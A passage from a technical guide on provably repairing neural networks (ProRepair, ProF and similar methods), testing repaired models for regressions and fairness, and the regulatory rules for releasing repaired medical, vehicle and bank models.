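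This example has two easy remedies. If the verifier returns the worst counterexample, x = 1, one repair is enough. If the tool must correct each counterexample with a margin of 0.1, w becomes 0.6, 0.9 and 1.05, and the loop ends after three repairs.

On real networks, the verifier's bounds may also be too loose to give either a proof or a counterexample to repair. The repair step may break an earlier fix, or the allowed changes may not include any solution. Practical tools therefore stop after a set amount of work. Unlike a failure of PRDNN, reaching this limit doesn't show that repair is impossible.

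### ProRepair

ProRepair, a 2025 method by Ma and colleagues, uses a loop of this kind. It changes the early layers, which extract features, and leaves the last few unchanged.

Suppose the last layers classify a picture as "pedestrian" by a sufficient margin when h₁ − h₂ ≥ 0.1, and a failing picture has the features (h₁, h₂) = (0.4, 0.6). ProRepair draws a small box around these features, extending 0.1 in each direction, and uses bound propagation to check whether every point in the box gives the right answer. If not, it moves the centre of the box to the most promising corner and checks again. After three moves the centre is (0.7, 0.3). The worst point in this box has h₁ − h₂ = 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, so the whole box is safe. ProRepair then adjusts the early layers by gradient steps until the picture's features are inside the box.

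For each region, ProRepair estimates the worst input, repairs the network on that input, and tries to verify the region. If verification fails, it cuts the region in half along the input dimension that combines a wide range with a strong effect on the output, then continues with both halves. Smaller regions give tighter bounds, which make counterexamples easier to find and proofs easier to complete. The tool gives up if it has more than 10,000 regions.

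The table compares the four methods on a digit classifier with six layers of 100 nodes. Each method used 100 corrupted images to repair the classifier, and the figures are averages over 15 kinds of corruption.

| Method | What it changes | Accuracy on clean images (96.3% before) | Accuracy on other corrupted images (75.3% before) | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRDNN | One layer of the second copy | 93.8% | 76.7% | 5 seconds |
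| REASSURE | Adds patches | 96.3% | 75.4% | 32 minutes |
| APRNN | Late layers | 93.4% | 80.3% | 100 seconds |
| ProRepair | Early layers | 95.6% | 88.1% | 1.6 seconds |

REASSURE did what it promises and little more. ProRepair's fixes carried over best, though its own developers ran the comparison.

The two groups disagree about which layers to change. When Sotoudeh and Thakur repaired SqueezeNet, changing early layers did more damage than changing late ones, and they suggested concentrating on the late layers. Ma and colleagues argue that large changes to late layers disrupt decisions about every class. In one of their examples, APRNN lowered accuracy by about 40 percentage points and ProRepair by 1.5.

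Both may be right about their own methods, since PRDNN has to make the whole correction in one layer, while ProRepair spreads it over many early layers and aims at features that later layers already handle correctly. A team should try both methods on its own network rather than rely on a general rule.

### Thirty-six repaired aircraft networks

On ACAS Xu, ProRepair repaired all 36 networks that broke a rule about distant, slow intruders, while APRNN repaired eight. Each network has about 13,000 parameters. ProRepair took 1 to 21 seconds per network and finished with 22 to 445 regions. APRNN started from more than 500 regions that the experimenters had created by hand.

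How ProRepair cuts regions contributed to the result. When Ma and colleagues made it always cut the input with the widest range, it repaired 34 networks and took more than twice as many steps on average.

But this rule is stricter than the one Katz and colleagues wrote. Theirs only required that "clear of conflict" not be the worst choice, while Ma and colleagues require it to be the best. ProRepair may be unable to handle the original because it is an either-or rule. The outputs that failed the stricter rule were acceptable under the original, so the aircraft didn't need these repairs.

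Ma and colleagues also don't report how well the 36 repaired networks perform on encounters the rule doesn't cover, because the original training and test data aren't public. A network that always outputs "clear of conflict" would pass their test too. They could have compared the networks' advice before and after repair on a random sample of these other encounters, which requires no training data. Without such a check, the result shows that ProRepair can find and prove solutions that APRNN misses, but not that the repaired networks are fit for use in aircraft.

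### How large a model can a proof cover?

The largest networks in the ProRepair experiments were image classifiers of two standard designs, ResNet-18 and VGG. ResNet-18 usually has about 11 million parameters. Ma and colleagues planted backdoors in these classifiers and gave each repair method 50 images containing the trigger.

The attack on one traffic-sign network blended a faint trigger pattern into the whole image. ProRepair raised accuracy on other images with the trigger from 1.2% to 89.8%, while accuracy on clean images fell from 98.5% to 97.2%. APRNN reached 6.6% on the images with the trigger and reduced clean accuracy to 58.5%. The same attack was harder to remove from a network with 100 classes, where ProRepair reached 32.8% on images with the trigger and clean accuracy fell from 75.5% to 70.6%.

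In all these repairs, the guarantee covers only the 50 listed images. The improvement on other images was measured by testing, as it would be for a heuristic method.

Proofs over regions involve smaller networks and tiny changes to the image. Ma and colleagues used small colour photographs and let a chosen number of colour values vary by up to 2/255. They tried 50 repairs for each number of values and compared simple interval bounds with the tightest bounds available in their tool.

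| Colour values that may vary | Repairs proved with simple intervals | Repairs proved with tightest bounds |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 49 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| 60 | 39 of 50 | 49 of 50 |
| 100 | 11 of 50 | 48 of 50 |
| 160 | 0 of 50 | 41 of 50 |

Each photograph has 3,072 colour values, so even 160 of them make up about 5% of the image. On handwritten digits, ProRepair succeeded in 49 of 50 attempts when all 784 pixels could vary, but each by no more than 0.001. The dusk crop has 12,288 values, and its brightness can vary 150 times as far in each direction.

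A team repairing the dusk failure should therefore use the brightness segment, which has only one dimension. PRDNN accepts line segments directly. ProRepair accepts only boxes, but the team can add a fixed layer in front of the network that turns the brightness value b into the full image, which makes the input set an interval. Similarly, the blood-pressure rule can be written as a box by replacing systolic pressure with systolic minus diastolic pressure and requiring the difference to be at least zero, which excludes the impossible patients.

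### A fairness repair worked through

ProF, a 2026 method by Ma and colleagues, repairs individual fairness. The example below is theirs. A model approves an applicant when y ≥ 0, where

y = 1 − 0.1·h₁ − 0.1·h₂

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + 6x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − 6x₂)

The protected attribute x₁ ranges from 0 to 8. The other attribute, x₂, may differ by up to 1 between similar applicants. The applicant (4, 0) has h₁ = h₂ = 4, so y = 0.2 and the model approves. The similar applicant (8, 1) has h₁ = 14 and h₂ = 2, so y = −0.6 and the model refuses.

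ProF must find the smallest change to the last layer that gives everyone in the set the same decision. Here, that change makes the model approve everyone. Because the two features are symmetric, ProF can reduce both weights from 0.1 to the same smaller number c. The model then approves everyone if c(h₁ + h₂) never exceeds 1, so c can be at most 1 divided by the largest possible value of h₁ + h₂. The methods differ in how well they estimate that value.

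**Box bounds.** Bound propagation first calculates that x₁ + 6x₂ and x₁ − 6x₂ both lie between −6 and 14. After the ReLUs, each feature lies between 0 and 14. The box treats the features as independent, so it allows both to be 14 at once, for a total of 28.

**Symbolic bounds.** These keep track of how each feature depends on the inputs. For any z between −6 and 14, ReLU(z) is at most 0.7z + 4.2, the straight line that touches it at both ends of the range. This gives

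h₁ ≤ 0.7(x₁ + 6x₂) + 4.2

h₂ ≤ 0.7(x₁ − 6x₂) + 4.2

Adding the two lines cancels x₂ and leaves 1.4x₁ + 8.4. Since x₁ is at most 8, the total is at most 19.6.

**The exact set.** At x₁ = 8, both expressions inside the ReLUs are positive for every allowed x₂, so h₁ + h₂ = 2x₁ = 16. No applicant in the set has a larger total.

| Description of the features | Largest h₁ + h₂ | New weight c | Total change to both weights |
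|---|---|---|---|
| Box | 28 | 0.0357 | 0.129 |
| Symbolic | 19.6 | 0.0510 | 0.098 |
| Exact | 16 | 0.0625 | 0.075 |

All three repairs are fair to the applicants in the set, but looser bounds force a larger change to the model, which also affects applicants outside the set. For example, the applicant (4, 3) is outside the set and has h₁ = 22 and h₂ = 0. The original model refuses this applicant with a score of −1.2. The repairs based on the exact set and the symbolic bounds still refuse, with scores of −0.38 and −0.12, but the repair based on the box approves with 0.21. The decision changed only because that repair had to cover a combination of features that no real applicant can have.

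The exact set would be best, but calculating it is impractical for a real network, which has too many linear pieces. Symbolic bounds are a compromise, but they complicate the solver's problem because the worst case depends on weights that the solver is still choosing, whereas the box has fixed corners to check.

ProF handles this with linear-programming duality. In the example, the solver can prove the limit by multiplying both symbolic inequalities by c, multiplying x₁ ≤ 8 by 1.4c, and adding the results. This gives c(h₁ + h₂) ≤ 19.6c, where the upper bound no longer depends on the applicant. In general, the solver searches for the new weights and these multipliers at the same time, and any multipliers that work amount to a proof.

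ProF also changes the earlier layers before it calls the solver. It takes 200 gradient steps that narrow the range of features within each set of similar applicants, while training on a few hundred records to preserve accuracy. The solver then needs to change the last layer less.

The solver has a yes-or-no switch for each applicant in the repair set, which determines whether that applicant's whole group of similar people is approved or refused. It sets the switches to minimise the change in the weights. In the example, refusing everyone would require a much larger change. The applicant (0, 0) has y = 1 whatever the weights are, so the constant would have to fall by more than 1. The solver has no data on who would repay, so a lender that wants to keep approving good borrowers can fix their switches to "approve" before running the solver.

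### What ProF achieved

Ma and colleagues tested ProF on nine pairs of a dataset and a protected attribute, with 100 repair inputs for each pair. They compared it with three heuristic methods, including "Flipping", which trains on copies of records with the protected attribute changed, and GRFT, which trains the model to give similar people closer scores. The table shows averages.

| Method | Repair inputs still treated unfairly | Discriminatory instances in full dataset | Accuracy lost (percentage points) |
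|---|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 9.22% | 10.56% | – |
| Flipping | 3.56% | 4.13% | 1.81 |
| CARE | 3.33% | 4.54% | 2.37 |
| GRFT | 2.78% | 3.02% | 3.32 |
| ProF | 0% | 0.43% | 2.27 |

The proof covers the result of zero unfair repair inputs, which holds in all nine settings. About 91 of the 100 repair inputs were already fair, so the repair had to correct only about nine. The fall from 10.56% to 0.43%, a relative drop of 95.93%, was measured, not proved, on complete datasets that include the training records and the repair inputs.

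Four tools that search for unfair decisions test the repair more strictly. After the repair, they found on average between 5% and 16% as many cases of discrimination as before, though one tool found 74% as many for race in the income data. A lender using ProF should run a search like this, because an average over existing records can hide unfairness that appears only for unusual combinations of attributes.

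On German Credit, repair lowered accuracy from 72.67% to 69.67%, whether the protected attribute was sex or age. The drop amounts to nine more errors on 300 test records, and the resulting accuracy is about what approving everyone would achieve on the full dataset. The repaired models showed no discrimination, even on 100,000 random inputs.

A model that approved everyone would produce both results, but so could a useful model that ignores sex and age and makes a few more mistakes. Ma and colleagues report only overall accuracy, without separate errors for good and bad borrowers, so there is no evidence that the repaired models approve everyone. A lender could find out by counting the bad borrowers each repaired model refuses, and should do this before looking at the fairness score.

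ProF took an average of 18 seconds per repair. The models came from earlier work on fairness verification, and Ma and colleagues don't report the models' sizes. They expect ProF to work on more complex models because the number of yes-or-no switches depends on the number of repair inputs, not on network size. But the solver can slow down sharply as the repair set grows, and larger networks generally have looser bounds.

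### What remains open after a proof

A network can be proved to satisfy a rule that is itself wrong, as the aircraft networks show. The ProF example has a similar weakness. If x₂ were a strong sign that someone could not repay, treating applicants who differ by 1 as similar would force the lender to ignore useful information, and no solver would detect the problem.

A provable repair can make behaviour worse on inputs outside the specification, as with the false pedestrian on the empty road, so the model needs the same tests for new errors as any other repaired model.

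Rounding can undo a repair because the smallest change usually meets the requirement with no margin. In the exact version of the fairness repair, the applicant (8, 1) scores exactly 0, just enough for approval. Rounding the new weight from 0.0625 to 0.063 lowers the score to −0.008, and the applicant is refused. Requiring a margin, such as y ≥ 0.05, avoids this but needs a slightly larger change.

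Compression is a larger risk. Car makers often store weights with fewer digits so that a network runs faster on the car's computer. Suppose the chip in the first example could store weights only in steps of 0.25. The repaired pedestrian weights (0.59, 0.22) and background weights (0.51, 0.28) would both become (0.5, 0.25), so the two classes would tie on every picture. Real chips use finer steps, but a real network has millions of weights, and the rounding errors can add up. The team should verify the compressed network, using the arithmetic of the computer that will run it.

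Finally, the proof covers only the network, so it doesn't rule out faults elsewhere, such as in the car's tracking software or planner. If a lender's database has two columns swapped, the network's answer can satisfy the specification and still be wrong.

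## Testing the repaired model for new failures

Even if a repair comes with a proof, the team has to run the old and repaired models on the same test inputs and compare their outputs one by one, because average accuracy can hide new failures.

### Keeping the test data separate

The team must not use the test set until it has chosen one repaired model with the validation set. All frames from one recording belong in the same set, and so do all data about one person, since a model may do well on a patient's second X-ray just because it trained on the first. Burgon, Sahiner and colleagues (2026) divided their chest X-rays by patient in *Learning, Potential, and Retention*. A lender should also keep its most recent applications for the final test, because the model will score future applicants.

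Choosing a model on the test set inflates its result even when nobody cheats. Suppose ten repaired models each have a true sensitivity of 95% but tend to miss different patients, and a team tests all ten on the same 200 patients with the disease. Some will do better than others by luck, and the best will score about 97% on average. If the team reports that score, it will overstate the model's sensitivity by about two percentage points.

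The same thing happens when a team tests a repair, sees it fail, adjusts it and tests again. *Towards Launching AI Algorithms for Cellular Pathology into Clinical & Pharmaceutical Orbits* (2021) recommends using a test set only once and collecting new data after any further tuning, although scarce data can make this difficult.

*Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (2022) treats repeated attempts as a multiple testing problem. Suppose an unacceptable model has a 5% chance of passing by luck. Over ten independent attempts, the chance of at least one pass is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%. The simplest correction limits the chance to 0.5% per attempt, which keeps the total at or below 5%. If the required sensitivity is at least 95%, the model must then catch 104 cases without a miss, up from 59. The correction works only if the team learns just "pass" or "fail" each time. If it sees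 which patients the model missed, it can tune the next repair to them. The paper's own procedures are more complex, and in its experiments they approved more of the acceptable changes than earlier methods did.

Collecting new test data each time avoids this problem but creates another, because a higher score may only mean that the new data are easier. Burgon and colleagues, who work at the FDA, separate the two effects by running the old model on the new data as well:

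learning = new model's score on the new data − old model's score on the new data

Suppose the old model scored 0.6 on the old data and the repaired model scores 0.8 on the new data. If the old model also scores 0.8 on the new data, learning is zero because the repair did not improve the score on that data.

They also calculate "retention", an average of the new model's scores on earlier datasets, with more weight on recent ones. In one experiment, they let only a classifier's last layer change while a new type of X-ray gradually entered the data. Retention stayed fairly stable, but performance on current data declined. A repair confined to the last layer may have the same limitation. Retention is an average, so it can't replace a count of regressions.

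### What to check

| Check | Test inputs | What to compare |
|---|---|---|
| Target failure | The repair set | Share fixed, or the proof |
| Similar unseen failures | The same kind of failure from other recordings, hospitals or months | Share fixed |
| Ordinary accuracy | A representative sample | Accuracy before and after |
| Regressions | Inputs that the old model got right | New errors, sorted by severity |
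| Robustness | Small harmful changes, recomputed for the repaired model | Inputs that only the old model withstood |
| Fairness | Matched pairs and whole groups | Discriminatory instances, approval rates and error rates |
| Critical subgroups | For example children, patients with a rare disease, or a protected group | All the measures above, separately for each subgroup |

Testers should count robustness regressions separately, because a model's average robustness can stay the same while it becomes less robust on individual inputs. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) describes how an update can cause these individual losses.

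Running the repair method on a healthy model also helps, because there is no fault to fix and any loss of accuracy is harm. Li and colleagues included healthy models in their tests and counted an edit as harmful if it lowered the score by more than half a point. None of the language model's edits, on healthy or faulty models, lowered it by more than 0.03 points. They also hid the test images from the language model, calculated every score themselves and wrote down what they expected before each round. A company can get similar protection by giving the test set to people who didn't work on the repair.

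### Repair rate and negative flip rate

The repair rate measures what the repair fixed, and the negative flip rate, which *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) introduced, measures what it broke:

repair rate = failures fixed / failures before the repair

negative flip rate = inputs right before the repair and wrong after it / all test inputs

Suppose a repair fixes 40 of 50 known failures, a repair rate of 80%. On a separate test set of 20,000 inputs, the repaired model has a negative flip rate of 0.5%, so the repair adds 100 new errors. If the old model got 1,000 of these inputs wrong and the repair fixes none of them, the total number of errors rises to 1,100 and accuracy falls from 95% to 94.5%.

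*Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022) divides the negative flip rate by the new model's error rate. Here the result is 100/1,100, so 9% of the repaired model's errors are new to its users.

The repair rate and the negative flip rate have different denominators, which makes an 80% repair rate look better than it is. If the team searched a million ordinary images to find the 50 failures, a negative flip rate of 0.5% would mean about 5,000 new errors in those images.

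Whether 100 new errors are acceptable depends on what they are. In the driving example, the penalty is 100 for missing a pedestrian and 1 for calling a car a van. If the repair fixes 40 missed pedestrians and the new errors are all cars labelled as vans, it removes 4,000 penalty points and adds 100. But the total would still improve if 39 of the 100 new errors were missed pedestrians, so the separate limit on missed pedestrians has to apply as well.

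In diagnosis, suppose 200 of the 20,000 patients have the disease. If all 100 new errors are false alarms, specificity falls by about half a percentage point, but if they are all missed cases, sensitivity falls by 50 points. Even if only ten of them are missed cases, sensitivity falls by five points, which could take a model from 97% to 92%, below a required minimum of 95%. The negative flip rate is 0.5% in every case, so the team has to report new missed cases and new false alarms separately.

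### Sixteen methods on five image datasets

The largest comparison of repair methods so far is by You and colleagues, who presented it at ICSE 2026, a software-engineering conference. They tested six methods that retrain or fine-tune the whole model, two that target particular layers and eight that target particular neurons. They ran each method three times on every dataset where it worked.

| Images | Network | Classes | Accuracy before repair | Test images |
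|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | LeNet5 | 10 | 97.9% | 5,000 |
| UTKFace (faces) | FaceNet | 2 | 90.3% | 1,976 |
| CIFAR10 (small photographs) | VGG16 | 10 | 86.2% | 5,000 |
| CIFAR10S (the same, some without colour) | ResNet18 | 10 | 65.5% | 10,000 |
| ImageNet (larger photographs) | DenseNet121 | 1,000 | 71.7% | 25,000 |

Each dataset had a repair set as large as its test set, and separate validation images for choosing among repaired models. This is much better practice than repairing on test data. One weakness is that the ImageNet validation images came from the training set, so the pretrained network had probably been trained on them.

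You et al. measured robustness and fairness as well as accuracy, repair rate and negative flip rate. They measured robustness by the attack success rate, which is how often a tiny deliberate change to an image makes the model misclassify it. For fairness, they took the gaps between two groups in true-positive rate and in false-positive rate, and averaged them. If those rates are 70% and 20% for one group and 66% and 18% for the other, the gaps are 4 and 2 percentage points and the average is 3. They measured fairness only on UTKFace, with images grouped by race, and on CIFAR10S, with images grouped by whether they are in colour.

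| Average result | Whole-model methods | Layer methods | Neuron methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative change in accuracy | +0.17% | −0.50% | −1.01% |
| Repair rate | 14.82% | 5.99% | 7.32% |
| Negative flip rate | 1.94% | 0.94% | 1.72% |
| Methods that worked on all five datasets | 3 of 6 | 0 of 2 | 5 of 8 |

The accuracy gain from whole-model methods is small and depends heavily on one result. HUDD raised accuracy on CIFAR10S from 65.5% to 68.8%, a relative gain of 5%. Averaging the individual results by dataset reproduces the published figures for layer and neuron methods, but not for whole-model methods, where it gives a gain of about 0.3%. Without HUDD's result on CIFAR10S, that gain falls to about 0.1%.

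Of the 63 combinations of method and dataset that worked, only 11 fixed more than 5% of the errors without lowering accuracy. Ten of the 11 used whole-model methods. No method was among the best on every measure, and the strongest repairs usually came with a cost:

| Method and images | Improvement | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Apricot, MNIST | Fixed 74% of errors; attack success down 70% | Negative flip rate 0.4%; nearly 14 hours of computing |
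| HUDD, CIFAR10S | Fixed 29% of errors | Negative flip rate 6.6%; attack success up 9%; fairness gap up 7% |
| Editable Training, CIFAR10S | Fixed 36% of errors; attack success down 24% | Negative flip rate 12.5% |
| INNER, CIFAR10S | Fixed 13% of errors; fairness gap down 8% | Accuracy down 8%; negative flip rate 9.6% |
| 3M-DNN, UTKFace | Fixed 17% of errors; attack success down 11% | Negative flip rate 3.2%; fairness gap up 44% |

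The best set of results came from Apricot's repair of the smallest network, but on ImageNet Apricot lowered accuracy by more than 10%. INNER had the best fairness results on both datasets where You et al. measured fairness, but attacks on the MNIST network it repaired succeeded 99.7% of the time.

The 44% increase in unfairness was a rise in the gap between groups from about 2.0 to 2.9 percentage points on fewer than 2,000 faces, which could easily be chance. You et al. advise against layer methods where fairness matters, partly because of this result. They also warn against DistrRep, although they couldn't run it on UTKFace and it reduced the gap by 2.5% on CIFAR10S.

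A simple equation helps to check results like these when all the rates come from the same test set:

new accuracy = old accuracy − negative flip rate + repair rate × old error rate

For HUDD on CIFAR10S, this gives 65.54 − 6.59 + 0.2864 × 34.46 = 68.82%, exactly the reported accuracy. For the HybridRepair method on the same images, the published negative flip rate is 34.27%. That would leave an accuracy of about 34%, but the reported accuracy is 65.10%, so the flip rate is almost certainly a misprint for something near 3%.

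You et al. also tried combining the old and repaired models, for example by averaging their scores. On face data, combining the old model with one repaired by Apricot reduced regressions, unfairness and vulnerability to attack while keeping accuracy fairly high. But this approach requires running both models, and it can undo a provable repair because the old model may outweigh the repaired one.

### Which methods didn't work, and what the benchmarks leave out

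Seventeen of the 80 combinations failed. In five, the repair lowered accuracy by more than 10%: Editable Training on three datasets, and Apricot and HybridRepair on ImageNet. 3M-DNN ran out of memory on ImageNet, and NeuRecover could not locate the fault in the CIFAR10S network because the network's saved versions differed too little.

The other ten combinations didn't meet a method's requirements:

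- REASSURE needs at least three consecutive fully connected layers, in which every node receives every value from the layer before. Only the MNIST and CIFAR10 networks qualified.
- VERE, a neuron method guided by verification, needs fully connected layers with equal numbers of inputs and outputs. It ran only on CIFAR10.
- NeuRecover had no earlier versions of the ImageNet network to compare.
- DistrRep couldn't run on MNIST or UTKFace, whose classes don't differ in importance.

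A team should check these requirements before it plans a repair, especially if a supplier provides only the finished network.

All five tasks involve assigning one label to each image. A loan model is usually smaller and takes tabular data instead of images, so methods that ran out of memory might work on it. But a lender can't count regressions among the people it refused, because it has no repayment record for them.

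In medical images the disease may be rare, so an average over all images can hide missed cases. The benchmarks also don't test whether a repair works on images from another hospital's scanner. In object detection, a regression can be a box in the wrong place or a pedestrian reported on an empty road, which classification accuracy doesn't measure. Li and colleagues' language model repaired fewer than half of the faulty detectors, so success on classification may not carry over to detection.

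### Testing fairness with independent tools

Tools that search for discriminatory instances use different strategies. ADF and EIDIG use gradients to search near the boundary between approval and refusal, while NeuronFair concentrates on neurons it identifies as biased. If a lender builds its repair set with one tool, the repair may remove mainly the cases that tool is good at finding.

Ma and colleagues ran four search tools on models before and after repair. One of the tools, GRFT, is also a repair method. The table gives their results for three heuristic repairs of German Credit models. Each number is the count of discriminatory instances found after the repair divided by the count found before it, so a value above 1 means the tool found more after the repair.

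| Repair method and attribute | ADF | EIDIG | NeuronFair | GRFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flipping, sex | 1.07 | 0.94 | 5.79 | 1.43 |
| Flipping, age | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.02 | 0.70 |
| CARE, sex | 1.11 | 1.04 | 0.13 | 0.67 |
| CARE, age | 1.08 | 1.15 | 1.40 | 0.63 |
| GRFT, sex | 1.20 | 1.01 | 0.05 | 0.63 |
| GRFT, age | 1.16 | 1.04 | 0.02 | 0.68 |

More than half of these ratios are above 1. After GRFT's repair for sex, its own search found 37% fewer discriminatory instances, but ADF found 20% more. Ordinary testing would have missed this increase, because the share of discriminatory instances fell from 2.6% to 0.2% in the dataset and from 7.4% to 2.0% among random inputs.

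A ratio of 1.01 isn't evidence of harm. Ma and colleagues report ratios without the underlying counts, so even a ratio of 5.79 could reflect a small number of cases before the repair. The tools can also generate applicants who don't resemble real people. A lender should examine the new instances before deciding how much they matter, but it shouldn't dismiss them just because an average improved.

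ProF's repairs scored zero with all four tools on German Credit, though this still doesn't rule out models that approve everyone.

### Acceptance criteria for three models

None of the laws and standards discussed earlier sets a limit on the regressions a repair may cause, and Burgon and colleagues don't propose pass marks for their measures. Each team therefore has to derive and defend its own limits. The criteria below are examples.

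| Model | Accept the repair only if | Basis for the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Driving: pedestrians at dusk | The brightness property holds, with a proof, for every picture in the repair set | The stopping distance determines when the network must detect the person; measurements of light at dusk should determine the brightness range |
| | It misses none of 3,000 test pedestrians that the old model detected | This shows a regression rate below 0.1% at 95% confidence; the 0.1% is a judgement |
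| | It reports no more pedestrians on empty roads than before | Needless braking can cause rear-end collisions |
| Clinical: collapsed lung on X-rays | It misses none of at least 72 cases without a chest drain | This puts the lower end of a two-sided 95% interval above 95% sensitivity |
| | It adds at most 50 false alarms for each extra case it catches | Clinicians judged a miss 50 times as harmful as a false alarm |
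| Credit: personal loans | No independent search tool finds more discriminatory instances than before | On German Credit, other measures improved while some tools found more |
| | It approves at least 98% as many applicants as before, with no higher expected loss per loan | Together these rule out refusing or approving everyone; the 98% is a business judgement |
| | The ratio of group approval rates doesn't fall, and the lender investigates any ratio below 0.8 | Four-fifths is a common screen without official standing in lending |

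The figures of 3,000 and 72 come from standard statistical calculations, but these assume independent cases, so 3,000 frames of the same few pedestrians wouldn't be enough. The 0.1% limit has a weaker basis and could reasonably be stricter on a street near a school.

A test that allows no failures will also reject some good repairs. If the repaired model's true rate of new misses is one pedestrian in 5,000, it still has a 45% chance of failing the 3,000-pedestrian test. A team that can collect about 4,750 pedestrians can allow one new miss and still show a rate below 0.1%. The team must choose that rule before it opens the test set.

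Some results should lead a team to reject the repair even if average accuracy has risen:

- The fix works on the repair set but not on similar unseen failures.
- The repaired model makes new errors of the kind that the team set out to remove, at more than the agreed limit.
- Most of the regressions fall on one subgroup. If 60 of 100 come from a group of 1,000 people in a test of 20,000, that group's negative flip rate is 6%, compared with 0.2% for everyone else.
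- The model passes only after the team has seen the test cases and adjusted the repair to them.
- Accuracy, repair rate and negative flip rate don't satisfy the equation above. Someone may have mixed up two test sets or two versions of the model, so the team has to rerun the tests before it can accept anything.

Rejecting the repair leaves the original fault in place, so any restriction on the old model's use has to continue.

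## Releasing a repaired model

Legally, a repaired model is a changed product, even if the repair altered only a few weights. In the radiotherapy audit, editing a few numbers changed which requests went to a physicist. The rules below depend on how a change affects a product's behaviour, risk or use, and none exempts a change because it is mathematically small.

### Planned changes to medical devices in the United States

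A device maker generally needs a new FDA authorisation before it releases a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. A predetermined change control plan, which FDA reviews together with the device, lets the maker release the planned changes without a new application. Congress wrote these plans into law in 2022, but FDA had already accepted one in February 2020 for Caption Guidance, software that helps staff take ultrasound images of the heart.

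The current guidance is FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). It keeps the three parts that FDA's December 2024 edition describes in detail:

- a list of the planned changes, with the performance each should achieve
- a protocol for collecting data, retraining, testing and updating, including pass marks set in advance
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of each change, alone and combined with the others

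The 2024 edition recommends that a plan contain a small number of specific, testable changes. It may cover retraining on new data to improve performance, accepting images from another make of scanner, or tuning the model for a subgroup of the approved patients. Every change must stay within the device's intended use.

The FDA gives the hypothetical example of software that raises an alarm when an intensive-care patient becomes unstable. The plan allows retraining to reduce false alarms, provided that sensitivity stays within a set margin of the original. If a retrained model meets this condition, the maker can release it to hospitals without a new submission. But if the model can also predict instability before it starts, the maker needs a new submission before advertising that ability, because the plan contained no tests for it.

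A plan for the collapsed-lung model could cover retraining on more X-rays of patients without a chest drain, but not sending patients home without a radiologist looking at the X-ray, because that would change what the model is used for.

If the plan specifies retraining and the team instead solves a linear program for the last layer, the release departs from the plan and probably needs a new submission, even if the linear program achieves the same goal and changes far fewer weights. A maker that expects to use a repair method should therefore name it in the plan.

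If a change misses its pass marks, the maker must not release it. The test may be repeated only if the maker traces the failure to something unrelated to the plan. Releasing a change in breach of the plan generally makes the device "adulterated" and "misbranded", and FDA can seize it or ask a court to stop its sale.

FDA also recommends comparing each new version with both the previous version and the original. Suppose a plan allows sensitivity to fall by at most one percentage point, and five updates each lower it by 0.8 points. Each update passes when compared with the version before it, but together they lower sensitivity by four points. The second update would fail a comparison with the original, because the total loss would then be 1.6 points.

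The main limitation for repair is that the maker must have foreseen the type of change. A maker that discovers an unexpected failure and has no suitable plan must submit an ordinary application.

### Significant changes in the EU

Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, the maker of a high-risk device, such as an implant, needs approval from the independent body that certified it for changes that could affect the device's safety, performance or conditions of use. For many other devices, the maker must tell the certifying body about substantial changes to the maker's quality system or to the range of devices covered.

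Devices certified before the regulation can stay on the market for a transitional period only if their design and purpose don't change significantly. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) points to official guidance with a flowchart and examples of software changes that do and don't count as significant. A maker should check the guidance before repairing an older device, because a significant change would mean certifying the device under the new rules.

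Under the AI Act's separate test, a change to a high-risk system is a "substantial modification" if the provider didn't plan for it in the original assessment and it either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. The modified system then needs a new assessment.

This test suits repair poorly because, read literally, it would cover even a repair that makes the model safer. The European Commission's general guide to product rules treats software updates and repairs as maintenance if they don't affect compliance, but a team that repairs a model because it is too inaccurate or too easy to fool is trying to affect compliance. Schnurr instead emphasises new or greater risks, and suggests that official lists of examples would help. The Commission must write guidelines on the subject under Article 96 of the EU AI Act, and was still working on them in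 June 2026.

Until the guidelines appear, the safest course for a provider is to describe likely repairs, with their limits and tests, in the original assessment. If a repair needs a new assessment, the Commission's product guide doesn't require the provider to repeat tests on aspects the repair doesn't affect.

If a hospital or lender repairs a model it bought and the repair is a substantial modification, the Act makes it the provider of the modified system, with the provider's duties. It may not have the training records or technical documents needed to meet those duties, so it should agree with the supplier on how to meet them before changing the weights.

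### Recalls and software updates for vehicles

In the United States, car makers certify their own vehicles, and no authority approves new software before release. Japan, most of Europe and many other countries use type approval, in which an authority approves a vehicle design before sale. UN Regulation 156 extends this system to software updates.

| | United States | UN type approval |
|---|---|---|
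| Who decides | The maker decides whether a fault is a safety defect, but NHTSA can investigate and order a recall | The maker assesses every update, and the authority decides on those that affect an approved system |
| Permission before release | Not needed | Needed if the update affects an approved system |
| What the maker reports | The vehicles affected, the defect, how the maker found it, and the remedy | The changes to the approved system and the evidence that it still complies |
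| What the public can see | The defect report, on NHTSA's website | Usually only the notice to vehicle users, which covers the update's purpose and any changed functions |

A US manufacturer has five working days to report a defect after deciding that it affects safety. The manufacturer can release the remedy before reporting the defect, as Waymo did with its school-bus fix. If NHTSA suspects that a remedy doesn't work, it can investigate the recall.

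Under Regulation 156, a maker must first show that it has a sound process for managing updates, including records of which software version each vehicle runs. Suppose it then repairs the network that misses pedestrians at dusk, and the automatic emergency brakes rely on that network. The brakes have their own UN approval, so the maker must assess whether the repair affects it. A better detection rate isn't enough to show that the approval is unaffected, because the repaired network might also make the car brake on empty roads.

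Under the US system, fixes reach the road faster and the public learns more about the fault. Reports may still contain few details of the repair, as with the school-bus fix, and outside researchers can't use such reports to learn which repair methods work.

### Changes to bank models

On 17 April 2026, US bank regulators replaced SR 11-7, their 2011 guidance on models. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) mainly concerns banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It covers neural networks that score loans but excludes generative AI and AI agents. The regulators plan to ask for information about AI models, according to KPMG (2026). They also withdrew a 1997 guide to examining credit-scoring models, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026).

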